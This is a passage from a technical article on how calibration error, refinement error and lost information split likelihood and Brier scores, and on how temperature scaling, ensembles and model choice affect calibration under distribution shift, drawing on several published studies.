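The calibration error here is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the forecast matches the frequencies and positive otherwise. ECE measures the same kind of mismatch, but with absolute gaps. The refinement error is an entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label remains given only the forecast. It is zero if all the inputs with a given forecast belong to one class. Its maximum with two classes is ln 2, about 0.693, reached when they are equally common.

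The Brier score splits in the same way. For two classes, the calibration error is the average of $(s-c)^2$ and the refinement error is the average of $c(1-c)$, where *s* and *c* now refer to one of the two classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces this decomposition to Sanders (1963) and its extension to all proper scores to Bröcker (2009). The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with the general result.

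For models A and B, the decomposition gives these figures:

| | Familiar inputs, A and B | Shifted inputs, A | Shifted inputs, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| of which refinement error | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| of which calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Brier score | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| of which refinement error | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| of which calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |

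Refinement error rises equally in both models because the forecasts of both now have a 20% chance of being wrong. The rest of the rise in model B's loss comes from overconfidence, which accounts for about half of the rise in its NLL but only a fifth of the rise in its Brier score.

### Harder inputs and lost information

Refinement error mixes two things, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate them. For log loss, with *S* for the forecast, *X* for the input and *Y* for the label, they write

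$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,S)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{I(Y;X\mid S)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

where *C* is the list of class frequencies for each forecast. Irreducible uncertainty is the entropy that would remain for a perfect forecaster who saw the whole input. Lost information is how much more the input reveals about the label than the forecast does. Researchers also call it grouping loss, because it arises when a model gives the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. If *Q* is the true probability given the input, the two-class Brier versions are the average of $(C-Q)^2$ for lost information and of $Q(1-Q)$ for irreducible uncertainty.

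Model A's refinement error of 0.500 could be anywhere from entirely irreducible to entirely lost information. If every shifted photograph is so blurred that even a perfect forecaster could give the likelier class a probability of only 0.80, all of the error is irreducible. The best achievable accuracy has then dropped to 80%, and model A achieves it, so the model is not the cause of the fall in accuracy. But if every photograph is clear and a better network would classify all of them correctly, all of the error is lost information.

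In an intermediate case, half the photographs might be sharp, with a true probability of 1 for the predicted class, and half blurred, with a true probability of 0.60. Irreducible uncertainty is then about 0.34 and lost information about 0.16. Model A is perfectly calibrated and no model could exceed its 80% accuracy on this mixture, so it cannot improve on either metric. But a network that assigned 1.00 to the sharp photographs and 0.60 to the blurred ones would be much more useful, because a clinic could send only the blurred half to a doctor, who would still see every mistake.

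The right response depends on which part has grown. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. Recovering lost information requires a different score or representation, which for a neural network usually means more training or a new architecture. Irreducible uncertainty is irreducible only given the inputs the model receives, so lowering it requires better inputs, such as a sharper image or a second photograph. Until those are available, the model should be less confident or hand the case to a person. Irreducible uncertainty can also rise under pure covariate shift, when the correct probabilities for each input stay the same but ambiguous inputs become more common.

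### Do networks really lose information under shift?

Lost information is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for each input. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, instead estimate a lower bound on the loss. They group inputs with similar confidence and use a decision tree to divide each group into regions based on the network's last internal layer. They then check on separate data whether accuracy differs between the regions. A network loses information if, for example, it gives 0.70 confidence to a group of images but is right on 60% of those in one region and 80% of those in another.

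They applied this to 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most of the networks showed substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The results were similar on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. The networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet validation images. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on average after recalibration on ImageNet-R, but it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Recalibration did not change the grouping loss.

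Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in BART, a language model they trained to recognise five topics of questions from Yahoo Answers. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those five topics, but did find it on five topics left out of training.

This is fairly good evidence that recalibration alone won't repair a network after a shift, even with plenty of new labels. But a lower bound near zero doesn't prove that a network has lost nothing, because the method detects only differences that are still visible in the last layer, and earlier layers may already have discarded useful evidence. The network did compute the information that the method detects, but its confidence doesn't reflect it. That information may be easier to recover than information the network never extracted.

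### Refinement error and class balance

Refinement error has the same weakness as average NLL when the class balance changes. In the harm-detector example, sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% while harmful messages fell from 20% of traffic to 2%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.197 | 0.146 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.064 |
| Refinement error | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| Entropy of the class balance | 0.500 | 0.098 |
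| Share of that entropy removed by the detector | 61% | 16% |

The decomposition shows that the detector is no longer calibrated, which was not visible in the average loss. But refinement error more than halves, even though the detector has become much worse at recognising harmful messages. This is because harmful messages are now so rare that forecasting 2% for every message would give an NLL of only 0.098.

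That figure is the entropy of the class balance. Subtracting the refinement error from it gives what forecasters call resolution or sharpness, which shows how much the detector's forecasts contribute. Here resolution drops from 61% of the entropy to 16%. The change in class balance explains some of this, since the share would have dropped to 46% even with the old sensitivity. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the Brier version of this decomposition and compares the terms only within each data set, because class proportions differ between data sets.

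### Estimating the parts

Computing the exact split requires the true frequency of each class for every forecast, which is hard to estimate because a network may never give the same forecast twice. Berta and colleagues prove that the two parts have an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Refinement error is the lowest expected loss achievable by relabelling the forecasts, which means replacing each forecast *s* with a forecast *g*(*s*). Calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling lowers the expected loss. For model B, the best relabelling replaces 0.99 with 0.80, which lowers NLL from 0.929 to 0.500. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the same characterisation for the Brier score and log loss.

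An evaluator can therefore recalibrate the model and compare its loss before and after. If the recalibration can change forecasts in any way, it overfits badly, because it can replace each forecast in the sample with the observed label. Berta and colleagues allow only temperature scaling, which fits a single number. They show that this recovers the exact split between calibration error and refinement error if the classifier is linear and the inputs of two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. For real networks the split is approximate, and any miscalibration that temperature scaling can't remove is counted as refinement error.

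That can be a serious problem under label shift. For the harm detector in its new traffic, the best temperature is about 1.02, which lowers NLL by less than 0.0001. The estimated calibration error would therefore be practically zero, although the true figure is 0.064. The detector's scores all need to be lower, and temperature scaling can't lower them all. Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced classes require an intercept, a second fitted number that moves all the log-odds up or down. With an intercept, the estimate here would be exactly right, because the detector produces only two different scores.

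More flexible methods have the opposite problem. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated several models on German Credit, a data set of loan applicants, with a curve that could take any non-decreasing shape. They fitted the curve on one part of the data and measured the loss on another. Log loss fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression but rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Estimating calibration error as the drop in loss would give −0.11 for the random forest, but the true error can't be negative. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) explains that no unbiased estimator of this calibration error exists in general. Small estimated differences between models are therefore unreliable, especially with few labels.

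### Calibration and refinement during training

The two errors also behave differently while a network trains. In the CIFAR-100 network described earlier, test NLL and error rate both dropped sharply at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when Guo and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. NLL then began to rise again while the error rate fell, and they concluded that the network was gaining accuracy at the expense of its probabilities.

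Likelihood probably fell because calibration error grew faster than refinement error shrank. Berta and colleagues point out that as a network becomes more confident to suit its training data, it becomes overconfident on new data, even though it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

They tracked both errors while training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the errors reached their minima at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither error. They turned off weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, to make the effect more visible, so it is usually smaller than their plot shows.

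Berta and colleagues tested whether this matters for choosing a network. Developers usually keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out validation data. Berta and colleagues instead kept the version with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and they applied temperature scaling to the final network under both rules. They trained two kinds of network ten times each on three image data sets. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered average test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 for one kind and from 0.798 to 0.771 for the other, while accuracy hardly changed. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the new rule made almost no difference. It helped on most of the 65 larger tabular data sets they tried, but results on small ones were noisy.

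A linear classifier shows why the minima of calibration error and refinement error need not coincide. In an idealised setting where the classes are normally distributed, the direction of the weight vector alone determines refinement error. The vector's length sets the confidence, and calibration error is zero when the length matches how well the direction separates the classes. Training changes both together, but they need not reach their best values at the same time. Berta and colleagues calculated that calibration error tends to reach its minimum first when most input features are about equally informative, and refinement error when only a few are. Choosing the model by refinement error reduced the loss by up to 25% in some of these idealised problems, compared with roughly 3% on CIFAR-100.

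All these experiments used test data from the same source as the training data. They show that a rising NLL doesn't always mean a network is getting worse at distinguishing classes, but they don't show which epoch would be best after a shift. Berta and colleagues add that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning on a specific task can undo this.

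### Comparing models at their best temperature

Calibration error that is easy to remove can distort comparisons between models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that comparing log-likelihoods without first optimizing each model's temperature can produce an arbitrary ranking. They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at each model's optimal temperature. Apart from the sign, it is close to the estimate of refinement error that Berta and colleagues use.

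To compute it, they split the test set at random into two halves, fit the temperature on one half, measure the log-likelihood on the other, and then swap the halves, so that no example is scored at a temperature fitted on that example. They repeat this five times with different splits and average the results.

Their clearest case concerns ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. In an ordinary ensemble, every network sees the same central crop of an image. With test-time augmentation, each network sees a different random crop, possibly mirrored. For 50 networks on ImageNet, augmentation cut the error rate from 20.6% to 19.4%, but it made the ordinary log-likelihood worse. At the optimal temperature the ranking reversed, and augmentation improved NLL from 0.788 to 0.739. The extreme random crops had upset the ensemble's calibration and hidden a real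 improvement. (With only five networks, augmentation made NLL worse even at the optimal temperature, 0.855 against 0.823.)

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, several methods that add random noise to a network's weights or activations had looked better than a single ordinary network, but in most cases the ordinary network matched them after temperature scaling.

However, by removing differences in confidence, calibration also made log-likelihood agree more closely with accuracy, raising their correlation from above 0.86 to above 0.95. Calibrated log-likelihood still uses the full range of forecasts, so it can detect lost information that accuracy misses, but on these benchmarks it seldom provided much information beyond accuracy.

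### Which temperature to use after a shift

Ashukha and colleagues studied only data from the training distribution, where a temperature fitted on held-out data is also nearly right for future inputs. After a shift, the best temperatures for the old and new data can differ greatly, and they measure different things.

A third model, C, also assigns probability 0.99 to every answer it gives and is right 99% of the time on familiar inputs. On shifted inputs, its accuracy falls only to 85%.

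| Shifted inputs | Accuracy | NLL, temperature fitted on old data | NLL, temperature fitted on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Model C | 85% | 0.699 | 0.423 |

All three models were calibrated on the old data, so the temperature fitted on that data is 1. At that temperature, model A has the lowest loss. With a temperature fitted on new labels, model C has the lowest loss, and models A and B have the same loss.

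Likelihood computed with the old temperature measures the system as deployed. If nobody is going to collect new labels, model B will give wrong answers at 99% confidence, and a score that first corrects this confidence hides the danger. Likelihood computed with the new temperature measures how well the system could do if someone labelled some of the new inputs and refitted the temperature. It is the right choice for a team that plans to do so, or for a researcher who wants to know which network still distinguishes the classes best. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* makes this distinction explicit, calling its own fit to the evaluation labels "descriptive, not a deployed correction".

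For a deployed system, it makes sense to report both the loss as deployed and the loss after refitting the temperature. The difference estimates how much refitting would help, which is 0.429 for model B, 0.277 for model C and nothing for model A. The evaluator should fit the new temperature on one half of the new labels and score it on the other, as Ashukha and colleagues do. If the system normally runs without temperature scaling, the loss as deployed should use its raw probabilities.

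When new labels are missing, an engineer can fit the temperature on old labelled examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of recalibration across domains for language models that grade answers, describes when such weighting can work under covariate shift. The relation between input and label has to stay the same, and the old data have to cover the kinds of input that now appear. Neither condition is safe to assume for a spam filter, because spammers keep inventing new wording.

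Even with new labels, a single temperature may not suit all the traffic. If half of model B's inputs are still familiar and half are shifted, its overall accuracy is 89.5%, and the best single confidence is 0.895, which is too low for the familiar inputs and too high for the shifted ones. Refitting a single temperature lowers the average NLL from 0.493 to 0.336, whereas fitting one for each half would lower it to 0.278. The difference of 0.058 is the information lost because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish familiar inputs from shifted ones. If the operator can tell them apart by other means, such as which scanner produced an image, it is better to fit a temperature for each group and report their results separately.

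## How do accuracy, likelihood and calibration behave in shift experiments?

In a typical shift experiment, researchers train a network on one dataset, then score it without further training on inputs that differ from the training data. Some researchers alter the original test inputs, for example by blurring photographs at five levels of severity, which lets them control the size of the shift. Others use inputs from a different hospital, region or camera. These natural shifts are closer to those a network faces in deployment, but they usually involve several changes at once.

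Most of the evidence in this section comes from four studies. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared methods of getting probabilities from a network, mostly on artificially altered data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 design families. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight imaging tasks and tested them under natural shifts. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks for satellite images under simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Shift usually damaged both accuracy and calibration in these experiments. The results differ on how quickly calibration decays and on whether a good result on familiar data predicts a good result after a shift.

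### Methods that accuracy can't separate

In their simplest experiment, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset further and further, or slid them sideways. They compared an ordinary network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble and stochastic variational inference (SVI). Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks that start from different random weights. SVI replaces each weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over many draws.

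Accuracy fell for every method as the digits were shifted, and the accuracy curves were too close together to tell the methods apart, but the Brier scores differed clearly. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered test digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones, because it was confidently wrong much less often. Choosing a method by test accuracy would therefore have ruled SVI out. On larger problems, however, SVI was hard to train and did not perform as well. On Criteo's advertising data, its median NLL was 7.5, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary network.

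The larger tests included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The team applied 16 kinds of corruption to each test set at five intensities, producing 80 shifted versions of each. The figures below are medians over these versions, and lower is better.

| | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
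| ImageNet, NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Criteo, NLL | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.577 | 0.552 |
| Criteo, ECE | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the median NLL by 0.25 without changing accuracy. In terms of the geometric mean probability of the correct label, that is a rise from about 0.33 to 0.42. The ensemble reached 0.52, partly because it also classified more of the shifted images correctly. (In the published CIFAR-10 table, the 25th percentile of NLL is higher than the 75th, so those two rows have probably changed places. That does not affect the medians.)

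NLL and ECE sometimes rank the methods differently. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ECE of the ordinary network but a worse NLL. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its forecasts were apparently less informative about which class was correct. On Criteo, the ensemble had about the same ECE as the ordinary network, but its NLL was 0.24 lower. A team that looked only at ECE would have preferred dropout to the ordinary network on ImageNet and seen no reason to use an ensemble on Criteo.

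### Temperature scaling on shifted data

On CIFAR-10, a temperature fitted to familiar images still improved calibration after the shift. The ordinary network was already overconfident on familiar images, so the fitted temperature lowered its confidence, which was also the change needed on corrupted images. But the correction was much too small for severe corruption. The scaled network had an ECE of at least 0.18 on a quarter of the corrupted test sets, while the corresponding figure for the ensemble was 0.11.

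Temperature scaling made likelihood worse on Criteo, a data set of 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features each. The network predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, which roughly imitates the way categories appear and disappear over time. Only about 25% of the examples are positive, so they reported AUC-ROC instead of accuracy. Temperature scaling cannot change AUC-ROC either, because with two classes it keeps the scores in the same order. But it raised the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829, probably because the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature would then have raised its confidence, making it more overconfident under shift.

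Forecasting 25% for every advertisement would give an NLL of about 0.56. On the median shifted set, the ordinary network did worse than this constant forecast, and the ensemble beat it only slightly. Most of the rise in the Brier score came from calibration error.

Whether an old temperature helps or harms thus depends on whether the network was originally overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) shows this with six image classifiers. The three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). This contradicts the trend in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where newer designs had improved on both measures.

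Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. The older ones were already overconfident and became more so. The change partly cancelled the newer networks' underconfidence, so their ECE fell. The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones.

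Recalibration can backfire in this situation, as a hypothetical two-class network shows. On familiar inputs, its confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.90. After a shift, both are 0.70, so it is perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling fitted to the familiar data multiplies the log-odds by about 1.59, which raises confidence on that data from 0.80 to 0.90. The same factor raises confidence on the shifted inputs from 0.70 to 0.79. The network is then overconfident on those inputs by 0.09, and its NLL rises from 0.611 to 0.635.

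At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. The fall in the newer networks' ECE is therefore partly luck, because two errors cancelled, but shift also changed their confidence relative to accuracy much less than it did in the older designs.

In the satellite experiments, Lehmann and colleagues used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The team froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of four data sets. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per data set, then tested the classifiers on corrupted images.

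Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the worst ECE of the 16 encoders on clear images, at 0.064 and 0.062. Under moderate cloud (level 3 of 5), Swin-Tiny had the best ECE, at 0.09, and Prithvi had the second worst, at 0.59. Temperature scaling raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under cloud by 0.069 and lowered Prithvi's by 0.066. This suggests that their results diverged because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clear images and Prithvi was overconfident. The signed calibration gap on clear images would have shown this difference.

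Averaged over encoders, temperature scaling barely changed ECE under moderate cloud. ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs. Average NLL improved by 0.20, but nearly all of that came from Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 3.28. NLL fell for eight encoders, including Prithvi, and rose for the other eight. A mean NLL over several models can depend almost entirely on the one with the most extreme errors, which is a reason to report each model separately.

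### What helps under natural shifts

A natural shift can lower accuracy as much as heavy artificial corruption does. In Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, a classifier decides whether a small patch contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a network that correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from the three hospitals in its training data, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two.

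Roschewitz and colleagues used this collection for one of their eight tasks. The others included mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different populations, wildlife camera images from new places, and drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs. They measured ECE and the Brier score, but not NLL. For each task they trained six kinds of network from random weights. They also fine-tuned several foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very broad collections of data.

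The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever recalibration method the team applied. The improvement was especially clear in their Brier scores, partly because the models also classified more images correctly. A comparison of model sizes indicated that the gain came from pretraining, not size.

This seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one network in that study had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. But those figures are for in-distribution ImageNet images, and ImageNet itself supplies over a million training images. The benefit of more pretraining data could be larger on shifted data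 or on tasks with fewer training examples.

Ensembles helped too. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged random combinations of three networks, and these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than the individual networks with every recalibration method they tried. Ovadia and colleagues had found that five networks were enough for most of the benefit. They also found that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or heavy shift, so the benefit of ensembles doesn't come simply from having more parameters.

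The ensembles in the satellite study were less effective. Under moderate cloud they lowered NLL for 11 of the 15 encoders tested this way, but reduced ECE by only 0.024 on average. Their five members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in the linear classifier on top. If cloud distorts the encoder's output, all five members receive the same distorted input. Similarly, two methods in the 2019 study that added randomness only to a network's last layer had median NLLs of 1.086 and 1.158 on CIFAR-10, close to the ordinary network's 1.120. This suggests that ensemble members need to differ in earlier layers as well.

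When Roschewitz and colleagues fitted the temperature, they added about one picture of a texture for every ten familiar images. They used the same texture collection for all eight tasks, although it had nothing to do with mammograms or chest X-rays. Surprisingly, this improved the calibration of individual networks under shift on every task, by both ECE and the Brier score. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data. After accounting for the textures, the team found no significant difference between the recalibration methods.

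A likely explanation is that a network cannot be right about a texture, so including textures favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. This would also explain why, on several tasks, the added textures made calibration worse on familiar data, sometimes substantially. Ensembles often need less correction because averaging already lowers their confidence. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse even on the shifted images, for example on mammograms, retinal photographs and lymph-node tissue.

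The best time to recalibrate an ensemble also differed between familiar and shifted data. Scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the average gave lower ECE on familiar data for most tasks. Changing the training led to the same conflict. The team combined label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, with entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain forecasts. Without recalibration, networks trained this way from random weights had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. But ensembles of these networks often had worse ECE on familiar data.

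An operator therefore has to decide how much calibration on familiar inputs to give up for better calibration under a shift that may not happen. If nearly all inputs are still familiar, ordinary temperature scaling may be the better choice. For a single network that will soon move to a new hospital, adding unrelated images seems well worth trying, because it takes little effort and needs no labels from the new site.

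### Does good calibration carry over?

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better accuracy and calibration on familiar data do not usually lead to better calibration under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reached a more hopeful conclusion after comparing models on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and on three natural shifts: ImageNet-V2, artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on the natural shifts.

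As corruption increased, calibration decayed more slowly in the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer than in other designs. Neither uses the convolutions common in older image networks. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on photographs similar to their training data but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. In some recent families, calibration decayed so slowly that the loss of accuracy was probably the more serious problem in practice.

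The 2021 study attributes part of the disagreement to what each side compared. Ovadia and colleagues kept the network design roughly fixed and varied the method that produced the probabilities. Temperature scaling, for example, chooses the temperature that minimises NLL on familiar data, so a good score there is weak evidence about anything else. The 2021 study varied the design of the whole network, from AlexNet (2012) to the best models of 2021. Across such a wide range, a network that does better on familiar data can easily do better on shifted data too.

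In that study, NLL and the Brier score also correlated strongly with classification error, so a plot of NLL mainly showed which models were more accurate. The Google team that ran the study therefore fitted a straight line predicting NLL from classification error and looked at how far each model lay from it. Differences between model families were easier to see in these residuals. The same approach would help determine whether a new model's better likelihood reflects more than its better accuracy.

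Newer work on recalibration methods mostly supports the pessimistic answer. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested models that match medical images to text descriptions. They ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on one data set, then again on data from another source. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

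Across 30 comparisons, tau averaged −0.06, with 17 negative values and 13 positive, and no comparison showed significant agreement. With only seven methods to rank, agreement must be very close to reach significance, so the near-zero average is more informative than the lack of significant results. No method was reliable on both familiar and shifted data.

In one experiment with fine-tuned language models, by contrast, methods largely kept their calibration ranking under shift. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, used 12 training methods to fine-tune Llama3-8B on easy multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on harder science questions, another science set and common-sense questions. In their published ECE figures, the ranking of methods on the easy questions correlates with the ranking on each of the other sets at a Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.79.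 The order may have held up better than that of methods that adjust a finished model because all 12 methods act during training. Moving between sets of multiple-choice questions is also a fairly mild shift.

Calibration can still worsen when the ranking is stable. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 92.8% on the easy science questions to 72.1% on the common-sense ones, while ECE rose from 0.065 to 0.254. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and would have fallen by only about two points while accuracy fell by 21. Xie and colleagues' method, which keeps the model's predictions close to those from an early stage of training, halved ECE on the common-sense questions to 0.125. The model was still badly overconfident, and accuracy, at 73.1%, hardly reflected the improvement.

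The satellite encoders' accuracy ranking changed less under cloud than their calibration ranking. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 under moderate cloud. Lehmann and colleagues found a tau of 0.39 between the clear and clouded accuracy rankings, which means that about 83 of the 120 pairs among the 16 encoders kept their order and 37 reversed. For ECE, tau was only 0.07, so about 64 pairs kept their order and 56 reversed, which is little better than a random ordering would give.

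Accuracy did not always have this advantage. Under moderate sensor noise, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and tau for accuracy was 0.05. At the highest noise level, tau was −0.13. Each value of tau is very uncertain because there were so few encoders, so the team puts more weight on the finding that agreement declined as severity increased under all three kinds of corruption.

The collapse of the calibration ranking may also be due as much to noise in the ranking on clear images as to the effect of cloud. On clear images, the ECE of all 16 encoders lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so sampling error could have reordered many of the encoders. Under moderate cloud, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.65, so the differences were much larger than any plausible sampling error.

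Rankings made under corruption were much more stable. For ECE, tau was 0.72 between the rankings under moderate and full cloud. The published figures also give a tau, at moderate severity, of about 0.80 between the ECE rankings under cloud and sensor noise, and about 0.57 between those under cloud and blur. So tests with sensor noise or blur predicted the calibration ranking under cloud far better than tests on clear images did. All three corruptions are synthetic, and natural shifts may have less in common. But a team that must choose a model before it knows the shift should probably test on several kinds of corrupted input, even unrealistic ones.

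### Can the model pass on its mistakes?

An operator may tolerate a fall in accuracy if the model's confidence is still lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high and passes other cases on, for example to a person. If it passes on a fixed share of cases, only their ranking by confidence determines which ones, so a badly overconfident model can still pass on the right cases.

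Accuracy can matter more than calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared two related networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost unless the networks passed on more than 70% of cases, whatever the cost of passing a case on. The result held for the other families in the study. However, the difference in calibration was small, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks like Prithvi, whose ECE rose to 0.59.

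Lehmann and colleagues let each satellite classifier refuse the 10% of images where it was least confident. When the images were clear, this raised accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased and turned slightly negative for some encoders, which means the refused images were classified correctly more often than the rest. They concluded that confidence-based refusal cannot avoid confident errors.

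Some of that decline follows from the lower accuracy alone. At an accuracy of 0.84, refusing 10% of the images can raise accuracy by up to 9 points if all the refused answers are wrong. At 0.15, the mean accuracy under full cloud, the same refusals would add less than 2 points because so many wrong answers remain. A smaller gain therefore does not by itself show that the confidences rank the answers less well.

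The team's other measure is more informative. It considers every possible share of refusals and measures how much higher the error rate is than under a perfect ordering, where every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A perfect ordering scores 0. For a model with accuracy *a*, a random ordering scores

$$-a\ln a.$$

| | Mean accuracy | Measured score | Score of a random ordering |
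|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Moderate cloud | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Full cloud | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column is approximate because it treats all encoders as having the mean accuracy. The measured score is about a quarter of the random score on clear images, half under moderate cloud and 70% under full cloud. So confidence still helped identify errors under moderate cloud, though much less than on clear images. But an operator who had set the refusal rate at 10% on clear images would refuse far too few cases, since about two-thirds of the answers were now wrong.

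Inputs from unknown classes cause a similar failure. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

Some of the satellite encoders seem to have responded too little to the corruption. Corrupting an image changed its internal representation less in encoders trained on satellite images than in those trained on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders' confidence also depended less on the size of that change. About 14% of their answers were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose representations had changed more than the median, against 6% for the other group. On clear images, the two groups had nearly the same accuracy and ECE. These are correlations among a few encoders that also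 differ in size and architecture. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, is an exception, because its representations changed little but it made the fewest such errors of all the encoders.

The team also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many functions consistent with the training data, so it can give less confident predictions on unusual inputs. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the team had to simplify it and tune it further after the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

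That is a poor trade-off for an operator with mostly clear images, unless there is another way to detect when clouds appear. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of clouds in the encoder's internal representation, for example in its distance from the representations of the training images. They did not test whether this would improve the forecasts.

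## When do likelihood and calibration scores mislead?

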